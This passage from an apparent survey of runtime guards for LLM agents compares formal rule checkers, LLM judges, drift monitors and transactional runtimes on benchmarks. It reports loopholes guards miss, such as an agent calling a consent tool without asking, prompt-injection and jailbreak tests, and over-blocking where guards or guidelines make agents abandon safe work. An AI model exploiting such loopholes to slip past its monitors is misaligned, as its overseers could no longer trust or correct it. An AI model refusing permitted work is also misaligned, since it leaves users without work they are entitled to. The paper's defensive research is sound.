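|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard had both failures in the tea-kettle task. It let the agent open the order without identifying the customer, then rejected so many other calls that the agent never made the exchange. AgentSpec left a loophole in one adversarial task, where it let the agent open someone else's order after correctly identifying the customer. Agent-C looked up the order's owner in the database and blocked the call. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's developers might have achieved a better score with their own rules.

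AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C on the airline tasks, by 2.8 percentage points, or between one and two tasks out of 50. This was the only Qwen3 comparison in which Agent-C did not have the highest utility. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

### Perfect compliance with imperfect rules

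Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it discards every call that would irreparably break a formal rule. Whether the agent also did what the shop wanted depends on how well the English rules were translated into formal ones. For example, the retail rules allow refunds to "an existing gift card", but the formal rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund tool checks whose card it is, the refund could go to a stranger's card.

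The rule about the customer's consent has a similar gap. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent must call before it changes an order. The tool only records that the customer agreed, so a model that calls it without asking satisfies the formal rule. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) accepts consent only through a separate trusted channel, ties it to the exact action and arguments, and lets the agent use it only once. In the experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced false confirmations.

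Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formal rules from the English ones. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones, 100% conformance and 42.1% utility. But the handwritten rule for opening a customer's profile requires the profile to belong to the person the agent has identified, while Claude's version, as printed, requires only that the agent has identified somebody. Ordinary customers ask about their own accounts, so these tasks would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

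The results also provide little evidence about later duties. The formal retail rules printed in the paper are preconditions, and its instructions for the rule-writing model explain only Before rules and forbidden sequences. The retail agent must also avoid making up information or giving subjective recommendations, but a guard that checks only tool calls cannot enforce this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class that this kind of monitor cannot check.

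Some errors in formal rules can be found before an agent runs. *Tether* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove that a set of rules guarantees, on traces of any length, a property the owner wants, such as keeping secret data away from the agent. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to look for traces on which a set of checks and a separate model of the task disagree. The checks may be too weak if they accept a trace that the model excludes, or too strict if they reject one that the model allows. In either case, the error could instead be in the model.

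Sankar and colleagues measured both kinds of error on τ²-bench, using Qwen models from 2026. Their guard uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the program applies the formal rules exactly as defined. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, while guarded agents executed none. A language model acting as judge still found violations of the English rules in 6.5% of guarded runs, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the formal rules left out.

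The guard was also too strict in places. It stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because two of its rules were stricter than the benchmark's. Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule a call had broken. With explanations, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% without them. Many of the rest were actions the agent had no right to take, such as changing another customer's order, so the low rate only partly reflects the guard keeping agents from permitted work.

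## Language models as judges of steps, plans and whole records

A solver can check that an agent identified a customer before it opened an account, but it cannot check whether a message to the customer was misleading. For rules about meaning, developers often ask a language model to judge the agent's behaviour. The judge can read free text and apply rules that nobody has formalised, but its verdicts come with no guarantee. It can do its work at three points in a task:

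| When it judges | What it receives | What it returns | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before one action | The user's request, the available tools, usually the history so far, and the proposed action | Safe or unsafe, often with a reason | "take" |
| Before a plan | The request and the intended actions, without their results | A verdict on the whole plan, sometimes with a fault to correct | "take, pay, leave" |
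| After the task | The request and every action with its result | A verdict on the whole record, often with the first unsafe step | "take, pay (accepted), leave" |

The first judge doesn't have the agent's plan, so it cannot determine whether the agent will pay. The user's request partly makes up for this. If the user asked for an apple, "take" fits the request, so the judge can allow it and check later whether the agent tries to leave without paying.

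The third judge reads the whole record, so it has the most information, but it may still call the honest shopper unsafe. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety test for agents that operate mobile phones, which counts a record as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. If "take" is unsafe by itself, then "take, pay, leave" is unsafe too, because the judge is applying a step-level rule after the record is complete.

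Other tests check the computer's state when the task ends. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives a desktop agent ordinary tasks with an added hazard, such as clearing the YouTube entries from a browsing history that also contains other sites. It then checks files, permissions and settings for damage. If an agent loosened a file's permissions and later restored them, a check of the final permissions would find nothing wrong.

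A judge that checks only the outcome can miss unsafe actions along the way. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without written instructions for ordinary tasks. Fifty runs that were safe without the instructions included an unsafe action with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a check on the goal alone would have missed the violation.

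### How StepGuard learns to judge

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model to judge both proposed actions and finished records. The model classifies each as safe or unsafe, indicates whether the context contains a source of risk, and gives the type of risk. It can also identify the unsafe step in an unsafe record.

StepGuard reports its verdict separately from the risk because an agent can face a danger and handle it well. In one test case, a user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares but told it to replace the verified data with an unsupported claim of fraud. The agent published only the verified signal. StepGuard correctly judged the record safe and still reported the malicious instruction.

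Real records of agents doing harm are scarce, so Zheng and colleagues generated artificial ones with another language model. Their procedure, StepGen, has five main steps:

1. Choose a type of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, along with 8 to 15 tools.
2. Write a plan for a task in which one action is marked as the first unsafe one.
3. Act out the plan with simulated tool results, which produces an unsafe record.
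4. Return to the point just before the marked action and write two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way.
5. Write a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.

The fourth step produces records with the same history but different actions, so the guard has to learn from the action itself. The fifth step discourages the guard from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger.

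Suppose a designer used this procedure for the shop and marked "leave" as the unsafe action in "take, leave". Both safe continuations would begin after "take", so the guard would learn that holding an unpaid apple is acceptable and leaving with it is not. If the designer marked "take" instead, the guard would learn something close to rule 1 ("never hold unpaid goods"). In either case, the safe continuations avoid the marked action, so the procedure never produces a safe example in which the agent performs that action and then repairs the damage.

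StepGen also discards groups of records that fail automatic checks for format, realism and correct labels. In one batch, only 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed. The final training set has 7,000 examples, half of them single actions and half whole records, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones.

### Balancing safety and usefulness

The model first learned to imitate 3,000 worked answers. After this stage, it judged 91.1% of unsafe test examples correctly, but only 69.3% of safe ones. A guard like this would block so many safe actions that an agent could get little done.

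Zheng and colleagues then trained it on the other 4,000 examples by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each example, and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earns 0.5 for the correct verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the correct type of risk. To correct the imbalance, they give more weight to whichever class the model currently judges less accurately:

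$$\omega_{\text{safe}}=1+\lambda\max\{-\Delta,0\},\qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}}=1+\lambda\max\{\Delta,0\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, measured relative to a target gap, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the target is equal accuracy and the model gets 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones right, $\Delta$ is −0.2, so safe examples count about 1.4 times as much as usual. The method ignores very small gaps and caps the weights. Another factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch.

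| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| With the adjustable weights | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| With fixed extra weight on safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% |

With adjustable weights, accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher on safe examples and 1.9 points lower on unsafe ones than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Fixed weights shifted the balance between the two much further. Overall accuracy was similar for all three methods, between 81.5% and 82.2%, so the choice depends mainly on which kind of error the owner prefers.

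The adjustable weights made more difference when the guard was protecting a working agent. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in data that the agent reads, they raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, a similar test with longer and less predictable tasks, the share rose from 60.0% to 66.7%. Attacks succeeded only 0.3 percentage points more often on each test.

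### Results with and without the guard

Zheng and colleagues ran the same agent with and without StepGuard on these two tests and on AgentHarm, which gives agents openly harmful requests and also measures performance on harmless ones. The harm column shows the share of attacks that succeeded, or for AgentHarm a score for malicious behaviour:

| Test | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | Legitimate tasks completed, StepGuard |
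|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% while usefulness fell by only 2.8 points. Those figures average the first two tests. On AgentHarm, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell substantially, by 18.1 points. ShieldAgent, another guard in the comparison, reduced the harm score on AgentHarm to 1.3, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of legitimate tasks.

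Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that checks tool calls before they run. It reduced the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the test. The written instructions had improved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks, and the agents kept some of that improvement with the guard in place.

### What the 575 errors show

Zheng and colleagues read all 575 of StepGuard's mistakes on five sets of recorded examples and assigned each a main cause. The guard flagged something safe as unsafe in 307 cases (false positives) and missed something unsafe in 268 (false negatives).

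| Mistake | Number | Share of its group |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | **307** | |
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious context that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor workflow mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised external action | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |
| **False negatives** | **268** | |
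| Missed malicious intent | 53 | 19.8% |
| Misunderstood or malicious tool | 47 | 17.5% |
| Authorisation or privacy violation | 47 | 17.5% |
| Risk that builds up over several steps | 47 | 17.5% |
| Planted instructions recognisable only in context | 44 | 16.4% |
| Harmful misinformation or content | 18 | 6.7% |
| Other | 12 | 4.5% |

None of these categories covers a rule that the agent broke and later put right. The largest group of false positives consists of actions that were permitted when the agent took them, such as a legitimate payment through a payment tool. These errors are evidence of paralysis, similar to a guard blocking "take" because thieves also take apples. To avoid them, the guard had to identify more accurately what the user had authorised, and seeing later steps would not necessarily help with that.

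In the 79 cases of suspicious context, the danger was in the agent's input, so they aren't necessarily transient violations, though they look closer to them. In the shop, this would be a note on the shelf telling the agent to steal. An agent that reads the note and ignores it has broken no rule, even temporarily. Some of the 79 records may also contain a brief violation, but we can't tell from the category. The workflow errors are inefficient plans and irrelevant steps, which are not violations either.

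The 47 false negatives in which risk builds up are direct evidence of loopholes, because the guard approved steps that looked acceptable individually but had an unacceptable combined effect. Other groups of false negatives may include similar cases, since Zheng and colleagues note that catching many of the missed risks required connecting facts from several steps.

Most of the errors also provide little evidence about blocking actions in advance. The size of each test set and StepGuard's accuracy on it suggest that about three quarters of the errors came from finished records, where the guard already had access to the later steps. Measuring how guards treat transient violations would require a different test, using pairs of records that are identical up to the violation but in which only one agent repairs it. The labellers would first have to agree on whether the repaired version is acceptable.

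### Separate guards for steps and records

StepGuard does both jobs with one model. *AgentDoG2* trains a separate model for each, and its step guard, AgentDoG-Step, learns from an adapted version of StepGen. During training, AgentDoG-Step has to name the source of risk even when the proposed action is safe. In a controlled comparison before any reinforcement learning, this requirement raised its score for recognizing safe actions, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 94.7 to 96.2. Such training might reduce mistakes like the 79 StepGuard made.

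The developers retested StepGuard on three sets of single actions. They scored each guard by the lower of two rates, the share of safe actions it allowed and the share of unsafe actions it caught. StepGuard averaged 81.8%, while the AgentDoG-Step model of the same size averaged 94.0%. Most of the gap came from one set on which StepGuard caught only 52.4% of unsafe actions, although it did well on the other two.

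The developers built a harder test for finished records, with 1,000 long tasks averaging 49 tool calls each. StepGuard judged 67.3% of the records correctly, and the record guard of the same size judged 80.3% correctly. The test gives the record guard an advantage because its developers made the test records with the same system that produced its training data, though from different source material. GLM-5.3, a much larger general-purpose model without this training, scored 83.4%.

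The long records include duties that an agent leaves undone, such as revoking access that it granted temporarily. Granting temporary access is a transient violation, acceptable only if the agent later revokes it. A step guard can judge the action that grants access, but if the agent never revokes it, there is no further action to block. A guard that reads the record afterwards can only report the lapse, as with a shopping agent that someone switches off while it still owes money.

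### Predicting a violation from the steps so far

A guard could also estimate where a task is heading and intervene early. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) does this with a statistical model instead of asking a language model for a verdict each time. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

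Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 training runs, separately for each type of task. If $P_c$ is the resulting table of probabilities for task type $c$, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is

$$\bigl[P_c^{\,h}\bigr]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. The monitor intervenes when the probability exceeds a threshold.

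They compared it with Claude Haiku, a small language model, which judged each step either alone or with the three most recent actions. The test used 72 further runs:

| Monitor | Violating runs caught, of 38 | Safe runs flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with three past actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

With some history, the language model raised false alarms in 16 runs, up from 13 without it. The increase is too small to show that history makes a judge worse, but adding history didn't solve the false alarm problem. SafetyDrift did far better and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

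However, much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, agents committed a violation in every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but only about 4% of technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without examining any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%), which is almost the same as the monitor's performance.

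The model also cannot represent a repair, because its record of data access can only rise and a violation is final. This makes sense for a leaked document, but a shop monitor built the same way would record that the agent had touched an apple and not that it had paid, so it would treat every departing shopper as a likely thief. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge a related problem in their labels. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but does not examine the contents, so some of the "violations" may be emails from which the agent had properly removed the sensitive parts.

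### Does seeing the plan help?

If guards block too much because they don't know what comes next, showing them the whole plan should reduce false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They attached six guards to a simulated household robot and gave it 300 safe tasks, as well as dangerous instructions disguised to get past its safety training.

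Two of the guards, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, are language models that can judge either the user's instruction before planning begins or the finished plan. Others use rules, sometimes with a language model's help. These are the results for text-only guards when DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions:

| Guard | What it judges | Safe tasks blocked | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
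| None | | | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 2.68% | 17.7% |
| Llama Guard | Whole plan | 18.39% | 20.2% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 18.06% | 17.5% |
| EMBGuard | Whole plan | 26.76% | 18.2% |
| RoboGuard | Whole plan | 3.34% | 23.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.68% | 31.6% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 74.92% | 15.1% |

Llama Guard blocked almost seven times as many safe tasks when it judged the plan, and prevented slightly less harm. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 2.68% to 21.67%. Seeing a plan is therefore not enough to reduce over-blocking.

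Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, "pick up the knife" may sound dangerous even when it is a step in the harmless task "slice some bread". The judge has to work out what the later actions do with the knife, just as it has to connect "take" with "pay". A formal plan checker like CaMeLoT makes such connections by following every path through a model of the plan, but a language model may just react to an alarming word.

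The earlier check judges an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same model would do better with a plan than with one action at a time. The guards that check each action differ too much from Llama Guard, and from each other, to answer that question. AgentSpec applies fixed rules and rarely interferes, whereas RoboSafe has a language model write safety conditions and blocks most of the robot's legitimate work. RoboGuard, which checks whole plans, had few false alarms but failed to intervene in 92.7% of the attacks.

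### Stopping or giving feedback

After a guard blocks an action, it can end the task or let the agent try something else. StepGuard's results come from the second approach. The agent receives a notice to reconsider that doesn't include the guard's reasoning, and then revises its action.

In OSGuard, the guard also explains each block. The agent gets two more attempts from the same state, and the task ends if the guard rejects both. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested this on 45 tasks:

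| Outcome | No guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with a safety violation | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after failed retries | | 2 |

Three tasks ended differently with the guard, which the totals do not show. One task that had ended in a violation now ended safely, and the guard stopped another unsafe one. It also stopped a task that the agent had completed safely without it. If the guard had ended every task at the first block, the agent could not have recovered in the first case. But three tasks are too few to measure the value of feedback, and most runs had the same outcome with or without the guard. In a separate test, the same guard had judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but only 50% of those drawn from tasks with added hazards.

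Sankar and colleagues' experiments with formal rules offer a more direct comparison. Their agents completed slightly more tasks when the guard explained its refusals.

Feedback helps only if the agent has an acceptable alternative. If the till has to scan an apple before the agent can pay for it, every revised plan still includes "take". A guard that blocks taking unpaid goods will then reject every revision, and the purchase fails much as it would have if the guard had stopped the task immediately.

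In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) give the agent advice before it acts and let it decide what to do, without blocking any action. They derived 15 guidelines from 461 records of coding agents making mistakes. Each guideline describes when it applies, what to avoid, any exception and what to do instead. For example, an agent should not change a failing test to make it pass unless the task asks for a correction to the test.

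Dai and Wang tested them on 100 coding tasks, each with one deliberately unsafe, impossible or ambiguous step among legitimate ones. Claude Code attempted each task three times with the guidelines and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and fully successful runs rose from 65 to 105 out of 300. Three reviewers, who could tell which runs had used the guidelines, classified their effects:

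| Effect of the guidelines | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, with some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, with legitimate work lost | 1 |

The guidelines made 129 runs safer and reduced legitimate work in 55. In a separate count, reviewers found 58 runs in which the agent refused or abandoned work that was still safe and possible. Without the guidelines, there were no such runs. Advice can therefore lead an agent to stop safe work even when no guard blocks it. An agent that rightly refuses one step may also give up on steps it could still have completed.

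## Holding back effects until the task is checked: Cordon and Atomix

Checking actions one at a time requires guessing what the agent will do next, while checking the finished record is too late to prevent anything. A runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, can avoid both problems. It lets the agent work through its steps, checks the combined result, and only then makes the effects permanent, as databases have done for decades.

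When a bank transfers 50 euros, its database subtracts the money from one account and then adds it to another. Between the two steps 50 euros are missing, which breaks the rule that a transfer never changes the total. The database allows this because it treats the steps as one transaction. It either makes both changes permanent (a commit) or undoes both (a rollback), and other programs cannot read the accounts in between. The rule only has to hold at the commit, so a transaction can break it temporarily as long as other programs cannot see the violation.

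Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, point out that this works badly for long tasks, because an open transaction can hold up everyone who needs the same data. An alternative from 1987 is the saga, a chain of small transactions that commit one by one. Each transaction has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If the chain fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. Outsiders can see a saga's intermediate states.

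Several groups adapted these ideas to language-model agents in 2026. For example, *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that explores, executes and validates in cycles and carries forward only validated updates. It scored 10.6% higher than existing agents, but transactions may not account for the whole gain because the agent also had other new components.

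### How Cordon checks a task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent investigating a software outage. The agent reads application logs, which happen to contain a secret access key. It then runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each call is routine, but the message may disclose information derived from the key.

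Cordon sits between the agent and its tools, and handles the task in six steps:

1. It opens a transaction and attaches each tool call to it.
2. It applies file changes to "shadow state", a private version of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this version, so it can build on its own changes before anyone else sees them.
3. It places outgoing actions, such as the Slack message, in an outbox, where they wait.
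4. It records what the agent derived from what. Here the chain runs from log to summary to message, and it stays intact even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.
5. Before the commit, it checks the chain, the file changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, so the Slack message fails.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. If the task fails, it discards both.

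The condition for a commit is

$$\text{commit}(T)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{valid}(T,C_t)\wedge\text{staged}(E)\wedge\text{recoverable}(W,D)$$

Here $T$ is the transaction, and $C_t$ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. The outgoing effects $E$ must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to undo the writes $W$ and deletions $D$.

Like a trajectory-level check, this check has the full record of the task, but it runs before anything leaves the system. Chen and colleagues argue that a check needs such a record. If a harmful task and a harmless one look identical to a check, it cannot reliably stop one and allow the other. For example, a filter that reads only the Slack message may not be able to tell a summary of ordinary errors from one that contains a disguised secret.

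Edit automata can enforce any rule by holding actions back, but only if the agent does not need the results of those actions. Shadow state also removes part of this limitation, because an agent under Cordon gets real results from its file changes, though not from a message in the outbox.

### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, one for each combination of nine types of existing defence and five types of risk. They also wrote adapters that imitate the existing defences:

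| Protection | Stopped before the harm | Detected afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command changed a file that controls remote access to the computer. A check on the tool request found nothing unusual, but Cordon ran the command in shadow state, found the change and blocked it.

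The perfect score calls for some caution because the same team built the workflows, the adapters and Cordon. The rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in such tests. The result shows that Cordon applies its rules to flows it can observe, but the developers of the other defences might have configured them better. All 45 workflows contained a violation, so the tests could not measure how often Cordon blocks harmless tasks that resemble harmful ones. For example, Cordon stops a task that deletes more files than its policy allows, even if the user wants a large clean-up.

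Results on two sets of ordinary tasks give some evidence about whether Cordon causes paralysis. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent succeeded on 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference of one task in 40. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the agent completed every task with and without Cordon.

To test rollback, Chen and colleagues ran five failed tasks three times each. Cordon undid the damage in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then resume in all 15 runs. With Git, the standard version-control tool, the agent could resume in 12 runs at best, because Git did not restore changed file permissions.

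Cordon's effect on task time depended on whether a reviewer approved the flagged actions. Tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved every flagged action and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter time to stopping long unsafe runs early, so Cordon may not speed up ordinary tasks.

Cordon can hold back only effects that pass through it. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a platform with a similar private layer, which contained file changes but not package installations, writes to service databases, scripts that ran automatically after a write, or calls to model providers.

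### Three kinds of effect in a holiday booking

An outbox does not suit a hotel reservation, because the agent needs to know whether the hotel has a room. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats effects differently according to whether the runtime can delay or undo them. In its example, an agent books a flight, hotel and car for a holiday, then emails a confirmation.

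| Effect | Example | During the task | At commit | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Writing a local file | Atomix holds it | Atomix performs it | Atomix discards it |
| Can be undone | Reserving a hotel room | The tool runs at once and returns a real confirmation | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Cannot be undone | Sending an email | Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

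If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels whatever the agent has already reserved, in reverse order, and never sends the email. The hotel still sees a reservation that later disappears, so outsiders can see more of the intermediate state than they could in a database.

Atomix also handles several agents that work on the same things. Suppose one agent wants to cancel an order while another changes its delivery address. Each transaction $T$ gets a timestamp $e(T)$ and a list $R(T)$ of the resources it has read or may change. Once the agent's calls have finished, Atomix "seals" the list so that nothing can join it. The transaction may commit only if

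$$\text{frontier}(r)\ge e(T)\quad\text{for every } r\in R(T)$$

The frontier of a resource is a timestamp before which all work on it has finished. Atomix also records the version of each resource that the agent read. If an earlier transaction has changed a resource since that read, the later transaction aborts and retries with current information.

In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent τ-bench's retail tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. With most alternatives, it completed between 0% and 7%. A simpler method, which restores the agent's saved state and replays its calls, reached 53%, a statistical tie with Atomix.

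The difference between those two methods was clearer for emails. In 500 trials, the task failed after the agent had asked to send an email, so the email should never have gone out:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Custom "try, confirm, cancel" code for the email tool | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Saved state and replay | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
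| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email mislabelled | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix's advantage over the other two methods with a perfect score was that it needed only about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 to 50 for the others.

The last row shows that Atomix depends on correct labels. If a developer marks email as something the runtime can undo, Atomix sends it immediately. In another test, an incomplete list of affected resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials.

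Atomix also does not judge whether a task is acceptable, so the owner still has to supply a rule for that. In a test with 22 invalid tasks, it committed all of them until a check was added before the commit, after which it committed none. In the shop example, Atomix without such a check would commit both "take, leave" and an honest purchase, because both are complete and neither conflicts with another agent's work.

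### When undoing is the only option

Compensation needs a reliable record of what to undo and how. Perera and colleagues' system logs every tool call and pairs tools such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`. When a call fails, the system first retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order of dependence.

They tested it on a group booking in which the third of three flights always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. The system left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs. Ordinary agents failed all three, even with instructions to clean up after errors. A stronger language model didn't help, and the system also failed all three runs with GPT-5.4.

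If the system finds no compensating tool, it assumes the original call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it creates a loophole. If nobody has registered "put back" as the opposite of "take", a rollback would report success while the agent still held the apple.

Some actions cannot be undone. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. Price quotes would have revealed the problem before any purchase, and temporary holds would have let the agent release both bookings.

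Runtimes often lack the information to choose between these methods. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has four optional labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", and 26% of the tools set none of them. No label shows whether a tool can hold a booking temporarily or identifies its compensating tool. Perera and colleagues propose a label for compensating tools.

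### Reserve, authorise, commit

The shop can use a temporary hold for both halves of a purchase:

1. The agent asks for an apple. The shop reserves one for ten minutes and returns the price.
2. The agent authorises the payment. The card company sets the money aside but does not transfer it.
3. The runtime checks that the reservation and the authorisation are both valid, that the amounts match and that the owner's rules allow the purchase.
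4. If everything is in order, the runtime collects the payment and the shop releases the apple. Otherwise, the runtime cancels both holds.

| Agent attempts | Before the commit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| take, pay, leave | apple reserved, payment authorised | sale |
| take, leave | apple reserved | check fails, apple back on sale |
| take, pay (card declined) | apple reserved | another try, or apple back on sale |
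| take, wait | apple reserved | reservation expires |

The honest purchase now complies even with rule 1 ("never hold unpaid goods"), because the agent holds only a reservation until it has paid. The market machine also prevents the transient violation, by delaying "take" until payment, but it leaves the agent without a price. Here the agent learns the price from the reservation and can change its mind without paying, unlike the agent whose monitor charges the card for every apple the agent picks up.

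In a shop with real shelves, the agent may already have the apple in its hand. It can undo "take" by putting the apple back, so "leave" is the effect to hold back until the check. Holding back "leave" in this way amounts to rule 2 ("never leave with unpaid goods").

In step 4, "commit both" means one call to the card company and another to the shop, so if the connection fails after the first call, only that one takes effect. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no runtime can rule this out by itself, as do Trofimov and Novikov. The two services would have to support a joint commit, in which each first guarantees that it can complete its part. A reservation and an authorisation come close to such guarantees, provided neither expires too soon. It is also safer for the runtime to collect the payment first, because a refund is possible if the shop then fails to respond. If the shop hands over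 the apple first, the owner may never get the money.

### When the agent needs a real reply

An agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer before it can get a reply. If the runtime holds the offer until the task is complete, no reply will come and the task will never finish. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the best available method for negotiation is to send the offer and compensate later if necessary.

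The same deadlock, which also affects edit automata, can occur in the shop if the agent reserves an apple and emails its owner about the price. Atomix treats email as irreversible, so it holds the message until the agent finishes, but the agent will not finish until it gets a reply.

A designer can split the task into two transactions, one for the email and one for the purchase. The runtime then has to check the email without information about later steps, just as a step-level check would. This does little harm if the email asks about an apple, but it matters more if the email makes a business offer. If a supplier buys materials after receiving the offer, withdrawing the offer does not undo the supplier's purchase.

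### When the task stops halfway

A crash is easiest to handle before the commit, because Cordon can discard its private changes, and in the shop both holds expire by themselves. Recovery is harder if the agent was running a command when the system failed. Cordon cannot determine how far the command got, so it requests a manual review.

A failure is worst just after an outside effect. Suppose the card company collects a payment but its confirmation gets lost. The runtime then has no way to determine whether the payment went through, so it could pay twice, wrongly assume success, or request a refund for a payment that never happened.

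*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two small open-weight models on 12 business workflows. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation got lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the call repeated an effect in 53% of trials.

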